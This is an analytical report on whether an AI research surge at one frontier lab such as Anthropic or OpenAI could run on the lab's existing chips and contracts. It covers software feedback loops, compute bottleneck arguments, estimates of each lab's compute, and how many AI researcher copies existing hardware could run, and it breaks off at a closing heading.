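# Whether an AI research surge inside one lab could run on its existing compute and capital

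## What the question is and what each side says

A research surge is a sharp speed-up of AI progress inside one company, caused by AI systems doing most of the AI research. It could happen at one of the frontier labs, the few firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable models. Suppose that next month one lab's models start coming up with the ideas, writing the code, running the tests and interpreting the results. The question is what the lab would have to buy, borrow or contract for over the following year that it does not already have.

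An AI research surge inside one lab might need very little from outside. The lab already has chips, electricity and cash, and better software might be all the surge needs. Or the AI researchers might use up the available chip time within weeks, and the lab would have to go back to chip makers, banks and power companies for more. This matters to people outside the lab because each new order, loan or power agreement gives one of those companies a stake in the lab's work and some information about it. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from a research group that studies advanced AI, adds that a surge without new chips or data centres would be faster and harder to govern.

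Part of such a surge has already happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, it drops to 1.4 when the data include other labs' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. AI systems were also not yet doing most of the work. According to Patel (2026), in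 *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" a little over 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February.

### Chips, software and contracts

A lab uses its chips to run experiments, train the models it will release and serve customers. In an experiment, a researcher changes something in the recipe for building a model, trains a test version and checks whether it is better. Experiments, training and the production of training data make up research compute, while running models for customers is serving compute. A surge adds to the demand for chips because AI researchers, unlike human scientists, need chips to run. Each AI researcher copy, meaning one running instance of a model that does research work, uses chips that cannot run experiments or serve customers at the same time.

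AI progress can come from more computing power or from better software. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) say that a developer can get more computing power by spending more money or by waiting for hardware researchers to build better chips. They illustrate the effect of extra computing power with OpenAI's GPT-3, which was basically a larger GPT-2 but could write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. Software covers nearly everything else, including the design of the network, the training algorithm, the data, fine-tuning (a shorter round of training that adapts a model to a role), and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts around the finished model.

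Some software gains let a model do things that no earlier model could do, and Eth and Davidson think these matter most. Others reduce the compute needed for the same performance, which has much the same effect as adding chips. If a test that took 1,000 chips for a day now takes 500, the lab can run two such tests in a day on the same 1,000 chips. Eth and Davidson estimate, with substantial uncertainty, that efficiency doubles roughly every six months before any surge.

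The capacity a lab "already has" also needs defining. Suppose a lab runs 500,000 chips today, has signed for another 500,000 that a cloud company will switch on in the spring, and would like a further million after that. The running chips are capacity in use. The chips under contract are committed capacity, which the lab must pay for whether or not a surge happens. The further million are new capacity, which nobody has yet agreed to build, finance or power.

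Much of the theoretical argument leaves out computing capacity that a lab has contracted for but not yet received. Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to isolate what software could do, and they say that in reality hardware would probably keep growing. The constant-hardware case is therefore too strict a test for a real lab. A surge could outgrow the chips now running without the lab having to sign new contracts, provided the chips already under contract arrive in time. Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars in such contracts.

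### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. The loops differ in whom they involve.

In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and methods for getting more out of a trained model. The lab uses these improvements to build a better model, which then does better research. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though fine-tuning and similar changes take much less time.

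In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the research and design work at companies that design chips (such as Nvidia), manufacture them (such as TSMC) and make the manufacturing machines (such as ASML). Existing factories then produce better chips, labs use those chips to train better models, and those models design even better chips. A new design can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 12 months to produce as many AI chips as already exist.

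The chip production loop increases the number of chips rather than their quality. Robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the additional chips train the AI that designs better robots. New factories take years to build.

Only the software loop could run without new agreements with outside suppliers. It is entirely virtual, and the lab can generate the data it needs to automate the work because the work is its own. Chip engineers work for other companies, and much of what they know passes from master to apprentice without becoming training data. The chip technology loop would therefore require a partner such as Nvidia, and the chip production loop would require much of the world's heavy industry. At Anthropic, even the software loop would run on other companies' machines, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

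A software intelligence explosion is a surge that keeps accelerating through better algorithms and data alone, with no additional hardware, so that each step forward takes less time than the one before. Davidson and colleagues point out that automation could bring a large initial speed-up that then fades because the feedback loop is too weak to sustain it. A lab that tripled its pace for a year and then levelled off would not have had an explosion, but it might still have made a lot of progress without signing new deals for compute or capital.

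### Would better software be enough?

The case that software gains could suffice for a long stretch comes mainly from Eth and Davidson. They argue that an intelligence explosion may not require AI to build better chips quickly, the step sceptics usually question. The chips that trained a model can afterwards run a huge number of copies of it, and those copies can look for software improvements. Each efficiency improvement also reduces the compute the next experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. If somebody found a way to train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size.

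Eth and Davidson add several ways to save computing power. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and work more on prompting and scaffolding, which need little computing power. They could also test on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson conclude that the first systems able to automate AI research fully could lead to dramatically better ones within months on fixed hardware. But the software gains they measure all date from years when computing power was growing fast, and they accept that many of those gains might stop without that growth.

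Critics object that AI research needs experiments as well as thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection in economists' terms. If the two are complements, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, a flood of AI researchers ends up waiting for chips and the process stalls. The paper itself finds it far from obvious that they are complements, since more thought can go into choosing and designing each experiment. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, takes the objection seriously. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, it wrote that with complementary inputs, any acceleration from software could last only until compute became the bottleneck. It added that it knew of no good estimate of how strong the complementarity is, so it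 is unclear how soon that would happen.

Past algorithmic advances also give the critics some support. A University of Chicago team reviewed the literature on these advances and ran some small tests. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports their finding that the largest advances had needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate, so researchers could not simply find them in small experiments and scale them up. If that holds in future, it undercuts the plan of testing small and extrapolating, on which much of Eth and Davidson's argument depends. However, the evidence comes from human researchers, who had more chips every year and little reason to learn to do without them. Eth and Davidson expect labor-intensive methods to become more competitive once labor is the plentiful input.

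Both sides can cite one of Anthropic's own experiments. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the company, describes a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using only about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are much more expensive to test.

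Others expect a surge to start on the lab's existing chips and then lead it to acquire more. Davidson and colleagues themselves predict that a developer in a hurry would begin with the quickest software gains and turn to hardware improvements as these ran out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason this shift might come early. Ideas are worth little if nobody can test them, so when AI makes researchers faster, each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, and the lab has a strong incentive to add research compute in proportion. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, compared with METR's figure of 80%. The size of this correction is easier to dispute than the incentive, because it depends on a model of how labor and chips combine.

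This last view is about what a lab would do, whereas Eth and Davidson and their critics disagree about what it could do. Even if software could sustain a surge for a year on fixed hardware, a lab with rivals close behind would probably order more chips if they made it faster still. That lab could spread the orders over months or delay them while it wanted to keep quiet, but a lab whose experiments had run out of chips would not have that choice.

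### What Anthropic has told investors

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that its ability to develop, train, improve and deploy frontier models depends on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). This is weak evidence against a surge on existing chips, because companies write risk disclosures to cover every hazard they can think of, and because the sentence covers both deployment and research. A lab whose sales are growing fast needs more compute every quarter to serve customers, even if its researchers need no more.

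According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus describes a core business plan of "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. The policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause.

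Anthropic's essay is less definite about chips than the prospectus. It says that if AI systems build their successors, the pace of progress would depend on the availability of compute or on how fast the systems discover more efficient algorithms, and it leaves open which would dominate. It also considers it possible, but unlikely, that chip fabrication or the expansion of the power grid will hold progress back. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has contracted for. Some of the additional compute would presumably come from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic warned its investors that these companies may "gain insight" into how much compute it requires.

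## How much computing power the leading labs have and how they use it

Labs rarely publish how many chips they have, so outsiders estimate it from electricity, spending and satellite pictures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five American developers had at the end of December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

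The labs use different chips, including Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so Epoch AI (2026) converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides the maximum number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which is about 1,979 trillion. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit reflects only the chips' maximum speed. A lab's real output also depends on how busy it keeps them, which Epoch AI does not estimate.

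| Lab | Central estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
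| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

The estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more computing power. Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI.

### How the estimates work

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity year by year, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into chip counts, assuming that OpenAI added Nvidia chip models in roughly the proportions Nvidia was selling them.

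An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of two and a half H100s, so the same power would run 2.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were a GB200. OpenAI had a mixture of old and new chips, which is how Epoch AI arrives at 1.74 million. Because the newer chips do more computing per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use. Electricity use roughly tripled each year, while computing power roughly quadrupled, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025.

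OpenAI's spending provides a second estimate of its computing power. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that this would have bought about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year at the rental prices of the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000.

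The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main source is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI uses a wider margin of error. Epoch AI also estimates that about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which perform somewhat less computation per watt than the rest of the fleet.

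The total is consistent with what Epoch AI knows about individual sites. Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. A second Amazon site in Mississippi may have added 200,000, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips. The spending figures are harder to reconcile with the memo, in which Anthropic has about 75% as much power as OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

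For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has a fair idea of how many chips each company owns but must largely guess how many its AI lab gets. It estimates that Google had bought about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and had 3.4 million of them running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing goes to Google Cloud, which sells computing to outside customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used about 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half, which together make up 46% of the total. For Meta, it assumes that a little over half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents in operation went to the AI lab and that the rest were used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users.

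SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has stated how many chips it installed at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its data centres near Memphis. The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2 was running by New Year. Epoch AI's two publications differ slightly here, at 615,000 and 635,000.

### Growth since December 2025

These estimates are a year old, and the fleets have grown a lot since. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier grew by another 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. Colossus 1 and the Rainier expansion alone would have enlarged Anthropic's December fleet by 40%.

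Anthropic's compute spending suggests even faster growth. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that these costs rose to 58% of revenue that quarter. Forlini found $5.6 billion of compute costs and $11.6 billion of revenue for the second quarter in the prospectus, which puts the earlier share at about 48%.

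Long-term contracts signed in 2025 cost around $1.20 to $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour, and rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026. At $1.50 to $2 an hour, $40 billion a year would rent roughly 2.3 to 3 million H100-equivalents, or two to two and a half times what Anthropic had in December. The true number is probably somewhat lower, since some of the money pays for things other than chips.

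Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects this spending to more than triple OpenAI's computing power. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, even after SpaceX had rented out Colossus 1.

The five labs together probably used less than half of the AI computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the computing power in operation. The central estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million.

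A lab that ran short of chips during a surge could therefore sometimes rent ones that somebody else was already using, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, instead of waiting for more to be made. But it would need a new contract and an owner willing to give up the chips.

### Research, training and serving

Only part of a lab's computing power is available for research. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that the research portion came to about $8 billion and 900,000 H100-equivalents. The research share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI had fewer customers.

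Labs use research compute for much more than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of the final training runs that produce those models with a company's total spending on research compute. The rest of that spending goes to experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that the company never releases.

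Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About $500 million of that, or 9.6% using the unrounded figures, went to the final training runs behind models such as GPT-4.5. The evidence on total spending is better for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both had to publish their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai $216 million.

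Neither company published the cost of its final runs. Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of calculations that went into each released model:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak calculations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. At 25% utilization, training a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations on chips with a peak of 989 trillion per second would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu did not know the true utilization or price, so they repeated the cost calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values. They also matched each year's spending with models released about three months later, since a company pays for a model before it comes out.

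Denain and Wu estimated that final training took 22.6% of research spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because they could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total. Still, at three companies of very different sizes, most of the research money went to something other than final training.

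At the end of 2025, OpenAI could probably have put between 540,000 and 900,000 H100-equivalents into experiments and related work, depending on whether it was training a new model at the time. The upper figure is all of its research compute. The lower figure assumes that final training runs took a tenth of research compute in 2025, as they did in 2024, and that all of this training took place in a single three-month run, which would have occupied 40% of the research chips while it lasted. Averaged over the year, the same tenth would have left about 800,000 H100-equivalents for other work.

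OpenAI's researchers were already using these chips, so in a surge AI researchers would take over the existing experiments or replace them with their own. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final training does, because experiments involve waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. The 10% is the final runs' share of spending, so their share of the calculations actually done was probably higher. Tireless AI researchers might also get more experiments out of the same chips by keeping them busy, though nobody has published how many more.

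A company without products could put all its chips into research, which would narrow the gap with the big labs but not close it. If it had $1 billion a year to spend on chips, its budget would be about a sixteenth of OpenAI's total compute budget for 2025 and an eighth of OpenAI's research compute budget. It could match OpenAI on one line of research if OpenAI spread its research chips over eight or more.

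### Anthropic's split in 2026

Anthropic puts a larger share of its computing into research than OpenAI did in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving, a split of about 60 to 40. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus conflict on the figures for 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports computing and infrastructure costs of $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of the year. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $8.945 billion for research and serving together.

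The lower figure is almost certainly right. If compute cost $8.945 billion in the half-year and $5.6 billion in the second quarter, it cost about $3.3 billion in the first. This agrees with earlier reports, cited by Epoch AI, that Anthropic's compute spending would rise from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the two quarters. Kahn's figures add up to $12.1 billion, which would mean Anthropic spent $6.5 billion in the first quarter and then less in the second, while it was adding data centres. The $9.7 billion may be Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries.

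*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also uses the lower total and estimates that less than a third of it went to serving customers. The $2.4 billion that Kahn gives for serving would be 27% of that total, assuming that nearly all of the $2.4 billion paid for compute. That leaves about $6.5 billion, most or all of it for research. By the same calculation, serving took about 44% a year earlier, so its share fell even though Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over that year.

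Anthropic could start a surge with most of its computing power already devoted to research, so it has less to gain than OpenAI from reassigning chips that now serve customers.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that labs regularly report how they allocate compute, and gives its own numbers as an example. During the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, about 12% of its AI research compute went to AI-driven research and development and about 6% to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

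The 12% is well below the roughly 26% of research and development that Anthropic reported Claude was leading in August. AI-led projects may have needed fewer chips than the others, or Anthropic may have calculated the two figures differently. Either way, AI-led research could have expanded several times over within the existing research compute if Anthropic had been willing to stop other projects.

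### Rented and owned chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, and OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts. In 2026 Anthropic added two suppliers, SpaceX and the AI chip rental company CoreWeave.

Anthropic still leases its computing under some newer arrangements that look more like ownership. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a single-purpose company, set up by investors, that borrows money, buys Google TPU systems drawing more than a gigawatt in total, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, but Forlini reports that partners will provide the land, power and buildings, and that Anthropic will lease the computing from them.

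For a surge, a rented chip is about as useful as an owned one while the contract lasts, because the lab can decide whether to use it for research or for customers. The exception is the computing that Anthropic pays for but Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Claude for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI notes that a lab may not have the control needed to move this capacity to research, and estimates that it made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

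The cloud companies have since become a larger sales channel for Anthropic. More than 40% of its revenue now comes through their marketplaces, and it does not disclose how much it pays each of them (Strauss and O'Reilly 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). If these sales use a similar share of the chips that serve customers, the capacity outside Anthropic's control is still only a little over a tenth of the total, because serving customers now takes a smaller share of its computing power.

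Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI can get more chips from a parent company without asking a cloud provider. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Google had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 that DeepMind did not use. Google could in principle have doubled DeepMind's computing power with these chips, but many were serving cloud customers under contract, including Anthropic, and others supported search and advertising. Meta had about 800,000 H100-equivalents outside its lab, many of them used to select the content and advertisements that bring in its revenue.

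SpaceX, by contrast, rents out chips that its own lab could have used. One customer, Google, agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company. If it is still renting more from a competitor at that price, it is unlikely to have many to spare for a surge at DeepMind.

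## How many AI researchers the existing chips could run

A lab with a couple of million H100-equivalents could probably run tens or hundreds of thousands of AI researcher copies on a small fraction of them. The estimate rests on a short formula:

copies = chips set aside × output per chip ÷ output one copy needs

Output here means tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model produces one token after another, whether it is writing code or reasoning before it answers. If a chip produces 1,000 tokens per second and each copy of the model needs 50 per second, the chip can run 20 copies, and 10,000 such chips can run 200,000.

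The lab decides how many chips to set aside. Output per chip is harder to estimate because it depends on the model, how much text each copy is working with, and how fast each copy has to run.

### What limits a chip's output

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example of running Kimi K2.6, an open model whose design is public, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi's trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, take up 500 gigabytes. The chips share 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to the processors.

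To produce one token, the rack has to move all 500 gigabytes from memory to the processors, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A single pass can serve many copies at once, since they all use the same parameters. But each copy also has its own record of the text so far, called the KV cache, and the rack has to read that too. When a copy is working with about 8,500 tokens of text, its cache takes up a little under 0.3 gigabytes. So, in theory:

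time per token ≈ 0.87 ms + 0.0005 ms × number of copies

A copy with the rack to itself would get about 1,150 tokens per second, while 800 copies sharing it would get about 790 each. Sharing slows each copy by less than a third and multiplies the rack's total output by about 550. Beyond roughly 870 copies, calculating speed becomes the limit instead of memory speed, so total output stops growing and every extra copy slows the others.

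Real racks produce less than this because chips wait for one another and rarely reach their rated speeds. Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 real test runs and estimates that the rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second.

Longer texts reduce output a great deal because the cache grows with every token and the model has to compare each new token with everything before it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, with every copy generating at least 35 tokens per second. The last column applies the formula to a lab that has 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had then, and sets aside 6% of them, or about 48,000 GB200 chips.

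| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output of all 3.4 million chips (tokens per second) | Output per chip (tokens per second) | Copies on 48,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 | 8 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 | 2.4 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 150 | 200,000 |

AI researchers would belong near the bottom of the table, because coding agents run for hundreds of turns and routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens of text, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and chips. The bottom row probably understates how many of them the chips could run, since it is based on processing all 128,000 input tokens afresh for each request. Most of the text in an agent's session stays the same from one turn to the next, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that the system can reuse the stored cache for that part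 if it has enough room to keep it. The row could also be too high, because the leading labs' models may be larger than Kimi, and nobody outside the labs knows by how much.

A lab can also make each copy faster by running fewer copies, but this greatly reduces total output. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) gives an example with 1,000 imagined future chips designed for running models. If the lab fits as many copies into memory as it can, it gets 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. If it spreads the model over groups of ten chips and lets only ten copies share each group, it gets 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by more than 90%. This happens because the chips spend nearly all their time moving the model's parameters, and each pass through them serves only ten copies.

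### Epoch AI's worldwide count

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the world's new chips could run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, two tools that write software. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make, so they start with projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027. They calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run.

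The existing chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models, according to the summary of the full report in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, Li and Bye equate this with 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

This is an upper limit on what the hardware could do, because it assumes that every chip runs agents and none are used for training or experiments. Chips made in late 2027 also may not be installed in a data centre for months.

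Scaling the worldwide number of agents down to the 2-million-chip lab requires an estimate of the computing power that number covers. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in new computing power at about 2.5 times per year. If sales keep growing at that rate, sales from 2025 through 2027 will total nearly 120 million H100-equivalents. Dividing the worldwide number of agents by that total gives 0.3 to 1.5 agents per H100-equivalent.

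The lab could then run about 560,000 to 2.9 million agents on all its chips. On 6% of its chips, it could run 34,000 to 175,000 agents, which would work as many hours as 140,000 to 740,000 full-time people. The upper estimate of 175,000 agents is close to the 200,000 in the bottom row of the table. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the two methods share some assumptions and the table is for Kimi rather than a frontier model. The range is probably somewhat high for a lab's existing chips, since most of the chips in the worldwide count are newer and better suited to running agents.

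### AI 2027's forecast

A much-discussed earlier estimate comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In the summary of its supplement on computing power, Dean forecasts that the leading lab will run about a million AI copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on 6% of its compute. The supplement's detailed table has a lower figure of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. That speed is a little under 40 times human speed on the scale Dean uses elsewhere, so the table implies less than half as much total thinking as the summary.

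The forecast still has a year to run, but some of its assumptions can already be checked, and its chip numbers have been close so far. Dean expected the leading lab to average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's fleet averaged roughly 1 million in 2025 and will average about 3.5 million in 2026 if it triples over the year. The fleet would then have to roughly triple again to reach the 15 million that Dean forecast for late 2027.

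Dean put research automation at 4% of the lab's compute in 2026 and 6% in 2027. The 6% is harder to check because no lab publishes a comparable figure. Anthropic's 12% of research compute for AI-driven projects may include the chips that run the experiments as well as those that run Claude. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a lab that started at 1% would pass 6% within three months, unless its total compute was growing nearly as fast. The doubling can't go on for long, since a year of it would multiply usage by about 4,000.

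The forecast also relies on chips that labs do not have yet. Dean assumed that AI would help the leading lab design its own chip for running models, with 7.2 terabytes per second of memory speed for every H100-equivalent of computing power. A GB200 rack has about 3.2 terabytes per second for the same computing power. On today's chips, the same share of compute would therefore provide less than half the memory speed, which usually limits an agent's output.

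Dean's forecast seems to assume too little text per copy and too much cache per token. It assumes each copy has an average of 20,000 tokens of text, while today's coding agents often have five times as many. But it also sets aside about 25 gigabytes of cache for those tokens, and Kimi, which compresses its cache, would need well under one. The model in Dean's forecast is ten times larger than Kimi, which explains some of the difference. If the leading labs compress their caches about as well as Kimi does, each copy would need less cache than Dean assumes, even with the longer texts.

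The forecast's most important assumption is that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while improving from the level of a typical human researcher to far beyond any human. In the forecast, the research surge itself produces that shrinkage, so the number of copies at the end of 2027 is partly a result of the surge. The forecast for early 2027 is a better guide to how a surge would start. It has 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second on 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.75 copies per H100-equivalent, which is in the middle of the range derived from Li and Bye. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added that 2027 was their most likely year for such events and that their median dates were somewhat later.

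Epoch AI's count also provides an independent check on the end-of-2027 number. A lab with a tenth of the world's new hardware could run 3.3 to 17 million frontier agents, or 200,000 to 1 million if it used only 6% of its share. Dean's figure of one million is at the top of that lower range. It is much more doubtful that the copies could also run at 50 times human speed, because a lab has to run far fewer copies to make each one faster.

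### More copies from the same chips

The world's capacity to run agents is growing faster than its raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that this capacity grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Li's index of chip performance accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. On these figures, an average unit of raw computing power can run about 1.8 times as many agents as it could a year earlier.

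A lab with a fixed set of chips would miss whatever part of this gain comes from newer hardware, so it would have to find its gains in software. One common technique, speculative decoding, has a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check all of them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, but most large providers probably use it already, so a surge could not count on getting that gain again. There may be more room to improve memory speed. The real test runs reached only about 30% of the hardware's rated speed, so perfect engineering could at most roughly triple the speed they achieved.

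A more efficient model can make a much larger difference. Li and Bye estimate that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, the same worldwide hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with the best models. Those agents would be less capable, but efficient models catch up quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

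If a lab can run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher today and cuts the computing each copy needs to one ninth, it could run 900,000 copies of the same quality on the same chips. Past falls in the price of running AI models overstate what a lab could do this way, because some of them came from better chips. The lab might instead keep 100,000 copies and make each one smarter by using a larger model or letting it reason for longer.

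### Would research labor then be plentiful?

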